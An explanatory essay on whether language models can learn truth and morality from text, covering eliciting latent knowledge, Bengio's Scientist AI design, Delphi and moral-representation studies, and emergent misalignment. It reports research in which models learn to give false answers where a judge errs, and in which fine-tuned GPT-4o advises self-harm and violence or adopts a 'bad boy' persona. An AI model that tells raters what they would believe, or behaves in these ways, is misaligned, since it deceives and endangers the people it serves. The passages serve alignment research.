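### Reporting what is so or what the rater would believe

Raters in a hurry make scattered mistakes as well as predictable ones. To study the predictable ones alone, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues built an automatic judge that was reliable on most subjects but wrong about fruit, because its training labels for fruit were reversed. They then trained models to answer questions about short passages in ways the judge would accept. The models learned to give false answers about fruit while mostly answering other questions truthfully. Larger models needed fewer fruit questions to learn where the judge was wrong. When all the training questions were about fruit, the models gave false answers on other subjects too.

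Some models evidently still extracted the truth from the passage. A trained GPT-3.5 answered that apples have high potassium when the passage described them as low in potassium, and that they have low potassium when the passage described them as high. The model had to use the passage's claim to contradict it both times. These examples are anecdotal, and others were less clear. The same model called bananas green whichever color the passage gave, but chose a banana when an artist wanted something yellow for a painting.

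This is a small case of a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, named eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Suppose a model knows more than the person rating it. It could learn to report what is true or what the rater would believe. If the rater is right about 90 of 100 questions, the first policy gets approval 90 times and the second 100 times, so training on all the questions favors the second. Removing the 10 questions the rater gets wrong would only make the policies tie, because they agree on the other 90, and the developer may not know which 10 to remove.

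More ratings of the same kind can't break this tie, but developers can break it by asking questions they know the answers to but the rater would get wrong. This is one reason to value proofs and resolved forecasts, even when the model will eventually be used for something else. A model could still learn to tell the truth only on questions that look checkable, so success on those questions doesn't guarantee honesty on the rest. Methods that use no labels are meant to avoid the rater's mistakes, but they may pick out the rater's opinion instead of the truth if the model represents that opinion prominently.

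### Truthfulness data and politics

Even training data made of plain facts can teach a model something besides truth. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used models of three sizes and four datasets, which covered common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science and obvious everyday facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

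The researchers tested whether political content or style explained the lean. Political content made up about 2% of the misconceptions and under 1% of the other datasets, and the lean appeared even though they had removed what they found. A model could also have picked up the lean from style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, it could have learned to give statements containing that word lower scores. A simple model that tracked only three-word sequences showed a similar lean when trained on the everyday facts, but not consistently on the other three datasets. So style may explain part of the lean, and the source of the rest is unknown.

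The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labor unions but reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining which issues are politically charged. The test statements could also contribute, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side sound more like a textbook.

Some of a reward model's political lean on climate could be accuracy, since statements that deny warming are false. But accuracy can't explain a preference between two statements of values about the death penalty or union membership. Facts about science or geography don't make either statement true, so a reward model that scores one side higher is measuring something other than truth.

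## Would it help to record every text as somebody's claim?

Proofs, measurements and resolved forecasts can settle only a small share of the claims people write down. One proposal for the rest is to give them to a model as records of who said what. The sentence "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" is false, but it may be true that a particular person posted it on a particular forum in 2019. A dataset of such records could be entirely accurate even if most of the claims quoted in it were wrong.

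The proposal is part of Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. Bengio and others described an early version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would weigh competing theories of the world by how well they explain the data, then answer a question by averaging their predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such a system should treat text and argues that it would be both accurate and safe.

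### Turning text into records

The first stage, contextualization, turns all source text into two kinds of records. A factual statement gives a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. A communication act states that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual statement becomes a communication act. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, Bengio (2025) treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The table applies these rules to some examples.

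| Source text | Record in the training set |
|---|---|
| A forum post claiming that humans use only ten percent of their brains | Communication act: this user claimed it on this forum on this date |
| The same sentence, spoken by a quack doctor in a novel | Communication act: this author published a novel containing the line |
| "Hello!" | Communication act: this person said "Hello!" |
| A scanner's reading of activity in one part of a brain | Factual statement |
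| A program's output for 17 × 24 | Factual statement: 17 × 24 = 408 |

The factual form is also used for hypotheses. The table has no record of whether people use only a tenth of their brains, so the system treats the answer as an unobserved variable and estimates its probability. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it. Other possible reasons are that the writer was selling a memory course or had copied the claim.

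### Estimating what is true

The central component, called the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might give a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. A language model instead gives probabilities for which words come next.

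The training target is the Bayesian posterior. Every theory that could explain the records starts with a prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories. That probability then rises for theories that predicted the records well and falls for the others.

A small case shows why this differs from counting how often a claim appears. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and two independent sources assert it. Each source is right 80% of the time, so it would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The posterior probability of the claim is

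$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

If the second source simply copied the first, its agreement adds no evidence, and the probability is only 0.80. A hundred more copies would not change that. But for the language models that Schuster and colleagues tested, a second copy of a table was often enough to change the answer.

Usually nobody knows whether one source copied another. Suppose copying and independence were equally likely beforehand. Copied claims agree more often than independent ones, so agreement raises the probability of copying to about 0.60 and lowers that of independence to about 0.40. The posterior is the average of the two answers weighted by these probabilities, 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.94, or about 0.86.

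A real system couldn't average over every theory, so a second network, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that might matter, such as "The second site copied the first." The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. A misleading proposal should do limited harm because the Explainer doesn't set the probabilities.

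The two kinds of record also let a user ask either whether a self-improvement blogger would say that we use only a tenth of our brains, or whether we actually do. A good Predictor should give the first a high probability and the second a very low one. Bengio says the first form of question would get roughly what an ordinary language model produces, while the second would get what the system has inferred about the world.

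### Why it might be accurate

Bengio and colleagues argue that facts often provide the shortest explanation of what people say. If a drug lowers blood pressure, that fact helps explain trial reports, prescriptions and patients' posts in several languages. A theory without it would need a separate explanation for each. The posterior should therefore favor theories that include the fact, and a Predictor trained towards the posterior should learn to use it.

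They also argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor would rarely be confident without good reason. At one setting of their definition, it fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or makes the corresponding mistake for probabilities near zero. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions users will ask. It doesn't address the hard part, which is whether a real network would converge in this way.

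The argument depends on several other assumptions. The data must contain enough information about how the world works, and the system must be able to express the correct theory. Words must keep their intended meanings when the system applies them to things no record describes. We must also assume that nobody selected the data to make the finished system produce a particular effect.

Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the data are poor. "Honest" in this design means the Predictor reports what the evidence supports, regardless of the effect of its answer. The result also depends on how reliable the sources are. If the two sources above were each right only 20% of the time, their agreement would lower the probability of the claim to 0.06. As with the three websites, agreement alone can't rule out that the sources are usually wrong, but factual records can anchor the estimate of their reliability.

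Most of those anchors would come from science, mathematics and computing. Elsewhere, the system would have to rely on its prior and assume that a source's reliability carries over from one subject to another. Popular myths are especially difficult because one widely read mistake can explain thousands of later posts as briefly as a fact can. For the brain, scans could show which explanation is right, but no such measurements exist for many other myths.

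Moral claims are harder still. People who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false will still agree that somebody said it, so the dataset can record the claim as a communication act. But if there are moral truths, Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would find them.

### Why honesty might bring safety

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". He and his colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that a model trained on people's approval may learn to influence those people. Recording goals and threats as things people said is meant to let the Predictor learn about human drives without adopting them.

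Training a system only to predict could still reward it for interfering with the world. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose, then makes the prediction accurate by playing badly. The design therefore forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor may still estimate those effects. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

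Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

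Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, since one misunderstanding could affect thousands of replies. The main theorem avoids this assumption by bounding the probability of a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar loss, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. The researchers give reasons to expect the product of the two to be small, but nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that any actual system would be safe.

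The argument also covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. It leaves out honest mistakes, people who misuse accurate answers, malicious prompts, and agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. It doesn't establish that the data contain enough information to recognize every hazard. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might contain knowledge that it can't express as statements.

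### Who sorts the text?

Nobody has yet published a complete method for contextualization. Bengio and colleagues specify what such a method must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. An obvious objection is that separating facts from claims already requires the ability that the system is supposed to learn.

Their rule of treating nearly everything as a communication act answers part of this objection. The software doesn't have to judge whether a forum post is true, because it records the post as a claim either way. It only has to recognize a measurement, a program's output or a proof. Bengio says the developers would reserve the factual form for data they are sure of.

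The boundary is still unclear. A temperature on a website is somebody's report of a measurement, and it could be mistyped or invented. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers inferred it from many studies. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but say elsewhere that scientific theories people communicate should count as communication acts. Most readers would accept both statements, but a developer who treats well-established conclusions as facts has to decide which ones qualify.

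Recording who claimed what is also difficult. If a neurologist quotes the brain myth in order to refute it, careless software could falsely record in the dataset that the neurologist believes it. Many web pages have no clear author or date, and without dates it is harder to tell who copied whom. The researchers expect rare errors of this kind and recommend checking the data and having the system express more uncertainty where safety is at stake.

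Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, are more confident that contextualization can handle deliberate deception. They argue that if the internet were flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained on a contextualized dataset would learn only about the people who wrote them. In the earlier calculation, this works if the system recognizes the pages as copies. But if one person sets up five sites that seem independent, and the system expects each to be right 80% of the time, their shared claim reaches a probability of 0.999. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying that contextualization gives partial protection against poisoned data but doesn't rule out attacks on the training data as a whole or on the sorting software.

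### Would the Predictor use the labels?

Correct labels may not be enough. The models in *Negation Neglect* came to treat claims plainly marked as false as true, though nothing in their training penalized this. The Predictor would also have to estimate the truth of each claim separately, and it would lose accuracy if its estimates conflicted with the factual records. Models have learned to treat random source tags differently under that kind of pressure.

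The labels could still fail because the Predictor would see few factual records outside science. It might come to take "X is true" to mean something like "people generally say X," and its answers to factual questions would then repeat popular opinion. When someone asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named this kind of drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

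Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would fit the data less well. "People use only a tenth of their brains" has to be consistent with its translations, with what follows from it, with claims that contradict it and with measurements of the brain. Popular opinion would fail some of these tests but is also fairly consistent, as the methods for finding truth through consistency showed. The researchers say their assumptions about meaning need empirical tests. They suggest comparing a system's answers to the same claim in both forms, and checking subjects where it rarely saw the factual form in training.

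### What LawZero has built so far

Testing the whole design would be expensive, because the Predictor isn't supposed to start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning such a model on contextualized data could provide some evidence more cheaply, but their paper reports neither experiment. In November 2026, the only experimental paper on LawZero's research page was about whether ordinary language models can detect changes to their own activations.

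Fornasiere and colleagues say they are developing the system and testing each component at increasing scales. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Until LawZero publishes results, the best evidence on whether models learn from source labels comes from much simpler experiments with tags and web addresses.

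## Can a machine learn right and wrong from what people write?

A model can learn from text that people call torture wrong. Whether it can learn that torture is wrong, and whether it will refuse to help a torturer, are separate questions. These abilities can be separate in people too. An anthropologist can predict the moral judgments of a society whose customs she finds abhorrent, and a swindler may know that cheating his customers is wrong and still do it. Most research on language models concerns only the prediction of people's judgments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgments of prepared scenarios.

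### Predicting people's verdicts

Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that a version of Google's BERT had learned a rough moral ordering of actions from text. They gave it questions about whether one should do various things and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Acts that people condemn lay towards one end and acts they approve of towards the other, although nobody had given the model moral labels.

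In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 1.7 million labels, which were crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new situations, it matched the crowdworkers' verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives 82.8% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt and 79.5% for GPT-4 without any.

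Delphi had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on verdicts from the same collection. But only a thousandth of the training examples brought it to 86.9%, so it must have learned much of what it needed earlier, from web text and questions about common sense.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also soon got it to produce racist statements, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

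Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements, each saying that a particular group of people has a particular human right. It wrongly rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have reflected actual conditions, since many homeless people can't exercise their rights in practice.

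*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi gives prescriptive verdicts even though its makers call it a descriptive model, and that averaging people's opinions can't replace debate. Jiang and colleagues say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments they collected. That defense is reasonable for a research tool, but someone who asks Delphi whether to skip work probably wants advice rather than a prediction of what a crowdworker would say.

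### How models represent morality

More recent work looks inside models. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six on base models from the Olmo family. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one without.

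The six directions were related but distinct, with an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Six probes for other concepts, including tense and topic, had an average cosine of only 0.013. The moral directions began to resemble one another within the first few thousand steps of pretraining, so models evidently learn this structure from text. However, moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't test whether emotion explains what the directions share.

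The theory groups care, fairness and liberty together, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together. The models showed no sign of this grouping and most consistently paired care with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the structure follows the training text, in which care and sanctity both involve protecting something vulnerable. That is plausible but untested. The test of the predicted grouping was very weak. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could never fall below 0.10.

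*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions across 14 models. It found that distinct moral directions emerge in pretraining and that post-training changes some of them. Steering a model along these directions predictably shifted its moral answers.

People's verdicts also depend on circumstances, and models match people less well here. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule. They then changed the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly or replacing strangers with family. For example, a model might choose to smuggle medicine in 20% of its answers when the patient is a stranger and 32% when the patient is the decision-maker's child, a shift of 12 percentage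 points. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, and stated benefits the smallest, at 8.3. For most of the models, stated benefits had the largest effect. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as they did. The comparisons for individual models are rough because they use only 20 dilemmas, but they show that a test using fixed scenarios can miss how a model weighs reasons.

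### Turning a model towards bad conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, so the flaws alone don't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give people flawed code without a good reason.

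One explanation is that models have a general distinction between good and bad conduct, and narrow training can move them towards either side. Much of the evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and training on each kind caused broad misconduct. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

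Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had the same effect in a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward may have activated a representation the model already had. They also found a feature in GPT-4o's activations they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. After the training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior. Anthropic's finding that training on chats about ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct in tasks with tools also fits their explanation.

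Other researchers doubt that there is one general distinction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on prompts whose activations before fine-tuning were closer to those for the training data. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73, but they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes it look stronger than it would for individual prompts.

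Li and colleagues also compared the directions associated with misconduct in different models. The directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misconduct from 4.5% to 1.3% of answers. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised its misconduct to 15.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls whether models behave well or badly.

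Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways, such as by deceiving people or discriminating against them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues saw the effect in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a model may lose some of its ability to keep different characters apart.

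The effect also depends on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could still repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Quick realignment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, but the results still suggest that training can push a model either way.

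Some of the bad characters that models imitate may come from stories on the web. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misconduct, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from them did. Training a model on stories about villains apparently matters less than training it to behave like them in the role of an assistant.

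This evidence fits several overlapping tendencies better than a single switch. Either way, being able to tell good conduct from bad doesn't by itself make a model favor good conduct, because it needs the same ability to write a convincing villain.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. If a model learns that nearly everyone condemns breaking promises, it doesn't follow that you ought to keep yours, unless we add the premise that people ought not to do what nearly everyone condemns. That premise is itself a moral claim, and a doubtful one, since whole societies have accepted slavery.

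The web contains many claims about what people ought to do, so a model trained on it can draw on many moral premises. But a claim's presence in the training text shows only that somebody wrote it, and no scan can show whether it is right, the way a scan can disprove the myth about our brains.

What a model could learn about morality from text also depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists think that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes. If so, moral writing is testimony about moral facts, and, as with the three websites, a model has to assume that people are right more often than not. The philosopher Sharon Street challenged this assumption in 2006. She argued that evolution favored moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes matched independent moral facts. If she is right, cultures could agree on a moral claim and still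 be wrong. Realists can reply that reasoning has corrected some of our inherited attitudes, including hostility to strangers.

According to constructivists, moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as finding principles that everyone could reasonably accept. If they are right, text is a better source of moral truth, because it contains people's judgments and complaints, the reasons they give each other, and many examples of the procedure at work. A model would still have to carry out the procedure well, and predicting the most common verdict might give a different result.

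Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. If they are right, a model could learn everything about people's attitudes without making a moral judgment of its own. To make one, it would need such an attitude, or something that guides its actions in the same way. It is unclear whether a language model can have either, and more text about human disapproval wouldn't settle the question.

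### Going beyond recorded opinion

Philosophers have proposed ways to improve on the opinions people already hold. In 1951 John Rawls suggested that we could discover people's moral principles by studying their judgments of many cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. As Jiang and colleagues explain, he later argued that ethics must also use principles to correct judgments. You start with judgments you are confident about and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise whichever seems less credible, and you continue until the two fit. For example, someone who values freedom but accepts slavery would have to give up one or the other. Rawls called the result of this process reflective equilibrium.

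Jiang and colleagues built a partial version of this. Their system splits a situation such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each one. It also applies ten general rules, including "do not kill", marks the contradictions and looks for the most consistent set of verdicts. In this example, it drops the positive verdict on achieving a greater good and classes the whole situation as wrong. Unlike Rawls's principles, the rules don't change in response to difficult cases.

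The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making moral convictions consistent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with. A bigot could make his convictions consistent by revising every sympathetic judgment. This old problem with coherence is worse for a model that begins with whatever judgments are most common on the web.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a more ambitious procedure in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and then act on those wishes where they agree. This would allow for moral progress, since the AI wouldn't be limited to our present opinions.

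But people's idealized wishes might not agree. A devout believer and a committed atheist might both become wiser and still want very different societies. The result may also depend on how the AI idealizes people, such as which facts they learn first, and its designers would have to choose that method without the procedure's help. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2022 that the idea was too complex for a first attempt at a very powerful AI.

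The blogger Scott Alexander sketches something similar in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). An AI would begin with the concept of morality in human literature, then ask what that concept would point to if we were smarter and more honest with ourselves. A language model suits this plan because it has already learned the concept from text. Alexander says we shouldn't start with such a plan, because we would get it wrong.

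### Whose opinions does a model learn?

A model matches the frequencies in its training text, so it gives the most weight to the people who write the most, even if an equally large community disagrees with them. Yu and colleagues note that training mostly on English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, and that the skew may persist in multilingual models.

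Delphi's source was even narrower, since its crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans. It correctly classified greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

More text from India could correct that mistake, because etiquette varies by place. It wouldn't settle whether the death penalty is wrong, since people who disagree about this usually aren't just describing their local customs. Better data would help a model report accurately who holds which view and why, but the model would still need some basis for choosing between those views to give its own answer.

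### Why knowing a norm isn't enough

Hume also argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his view, knowing that a lie would hurt a friend stops you from telling it only if you care about the friend. Some philosophers disagree and hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a system unmoved by its moral verdicts would only be predicting what people say.

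Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting a saint's diary and a blackmailer's letter. Knowledge of moral norms helps with both, since a blackmailer's threats work because he knows what his victim is ashamed of. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy" persona. They could evidently recognize their conduct as bad while continuing it.

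### Would a truth-seeking machine be good?

In 2023, Elon Musk suggested that his company xAI could avoid programming morality into an AI by making it "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He thought such an AI would favor humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. One attraction of this approach is that nobody would have to decide whose morality to use. Truth-seeking would also correct some moral mistakes. For example, someone who persecutes a minority over a supposed conspiracy loses that reason on learning that the conspiracy was invented.

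Alexander likes the motive behind the plan but has two objections. First, being curious about something doesn't mean caring about its welfare. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or study half of humanity and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest in us once it had learned all it wanted to know.

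His second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI precisely this goal. If a developer rewards an AI for exploring, the AI might learn to value discovery, or it might learn to value certainty about the position of every atom, which would be easier to achieve in an empty solar system. Both goals could produce the same behavior during training. Alexander therefore prefers an AI that follows orders for now, because its owner could tell it to stop, though the owner's orders may not be good.

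*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that xAI's plan has already gone wrong. After its chatbot Grok was told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably give a system the goal they intend. It is weak evidence of how a system that cared only about truth would behave, because antisemitic accusations aren't well substantiated. The case against that system rests on Hume's gap, since even a complete and accurate account of the world wouldn't determine what the system should want.

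### What principles and ratings add

Developers don't rely on a model to find good values by itself. They use ratings to give it a tendency to behave in certain ways as well as knowledge of how people behave. But a few thousand ratings don't determine which value should take priority in a new situation.

A model can be trained to follow written principles. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model criticizes its own draft against a principle, rewrites the draft and is trained on the revision. A model then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles can be short because the model has already learned from text what words like "cruel" and "honest" mean. This is also why models can produce useful labels for helpfulness without human raters. Outsiders can read the principles and argue with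 them, which they can't easily do with thousands of separate ratings. But people still have to write the principles, and a model trained to follow them inherits the writers' mistakes.

It is hard to say how much of a finished model's good conduct comes from this stage. The version of GPT-4o without safety training misbehaved on 7% of Wang and colleagues' test, and its responses included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't generally malicious. Its good behavior could have come from pretraining or from the rest of its post-training. Developers also try to instill good conduct earlier, by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text.

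Someone who can fine-tune a model can fairly easily undo the good conduct it learned in post-training. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained open models, each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% after the same amount of training on good advice.
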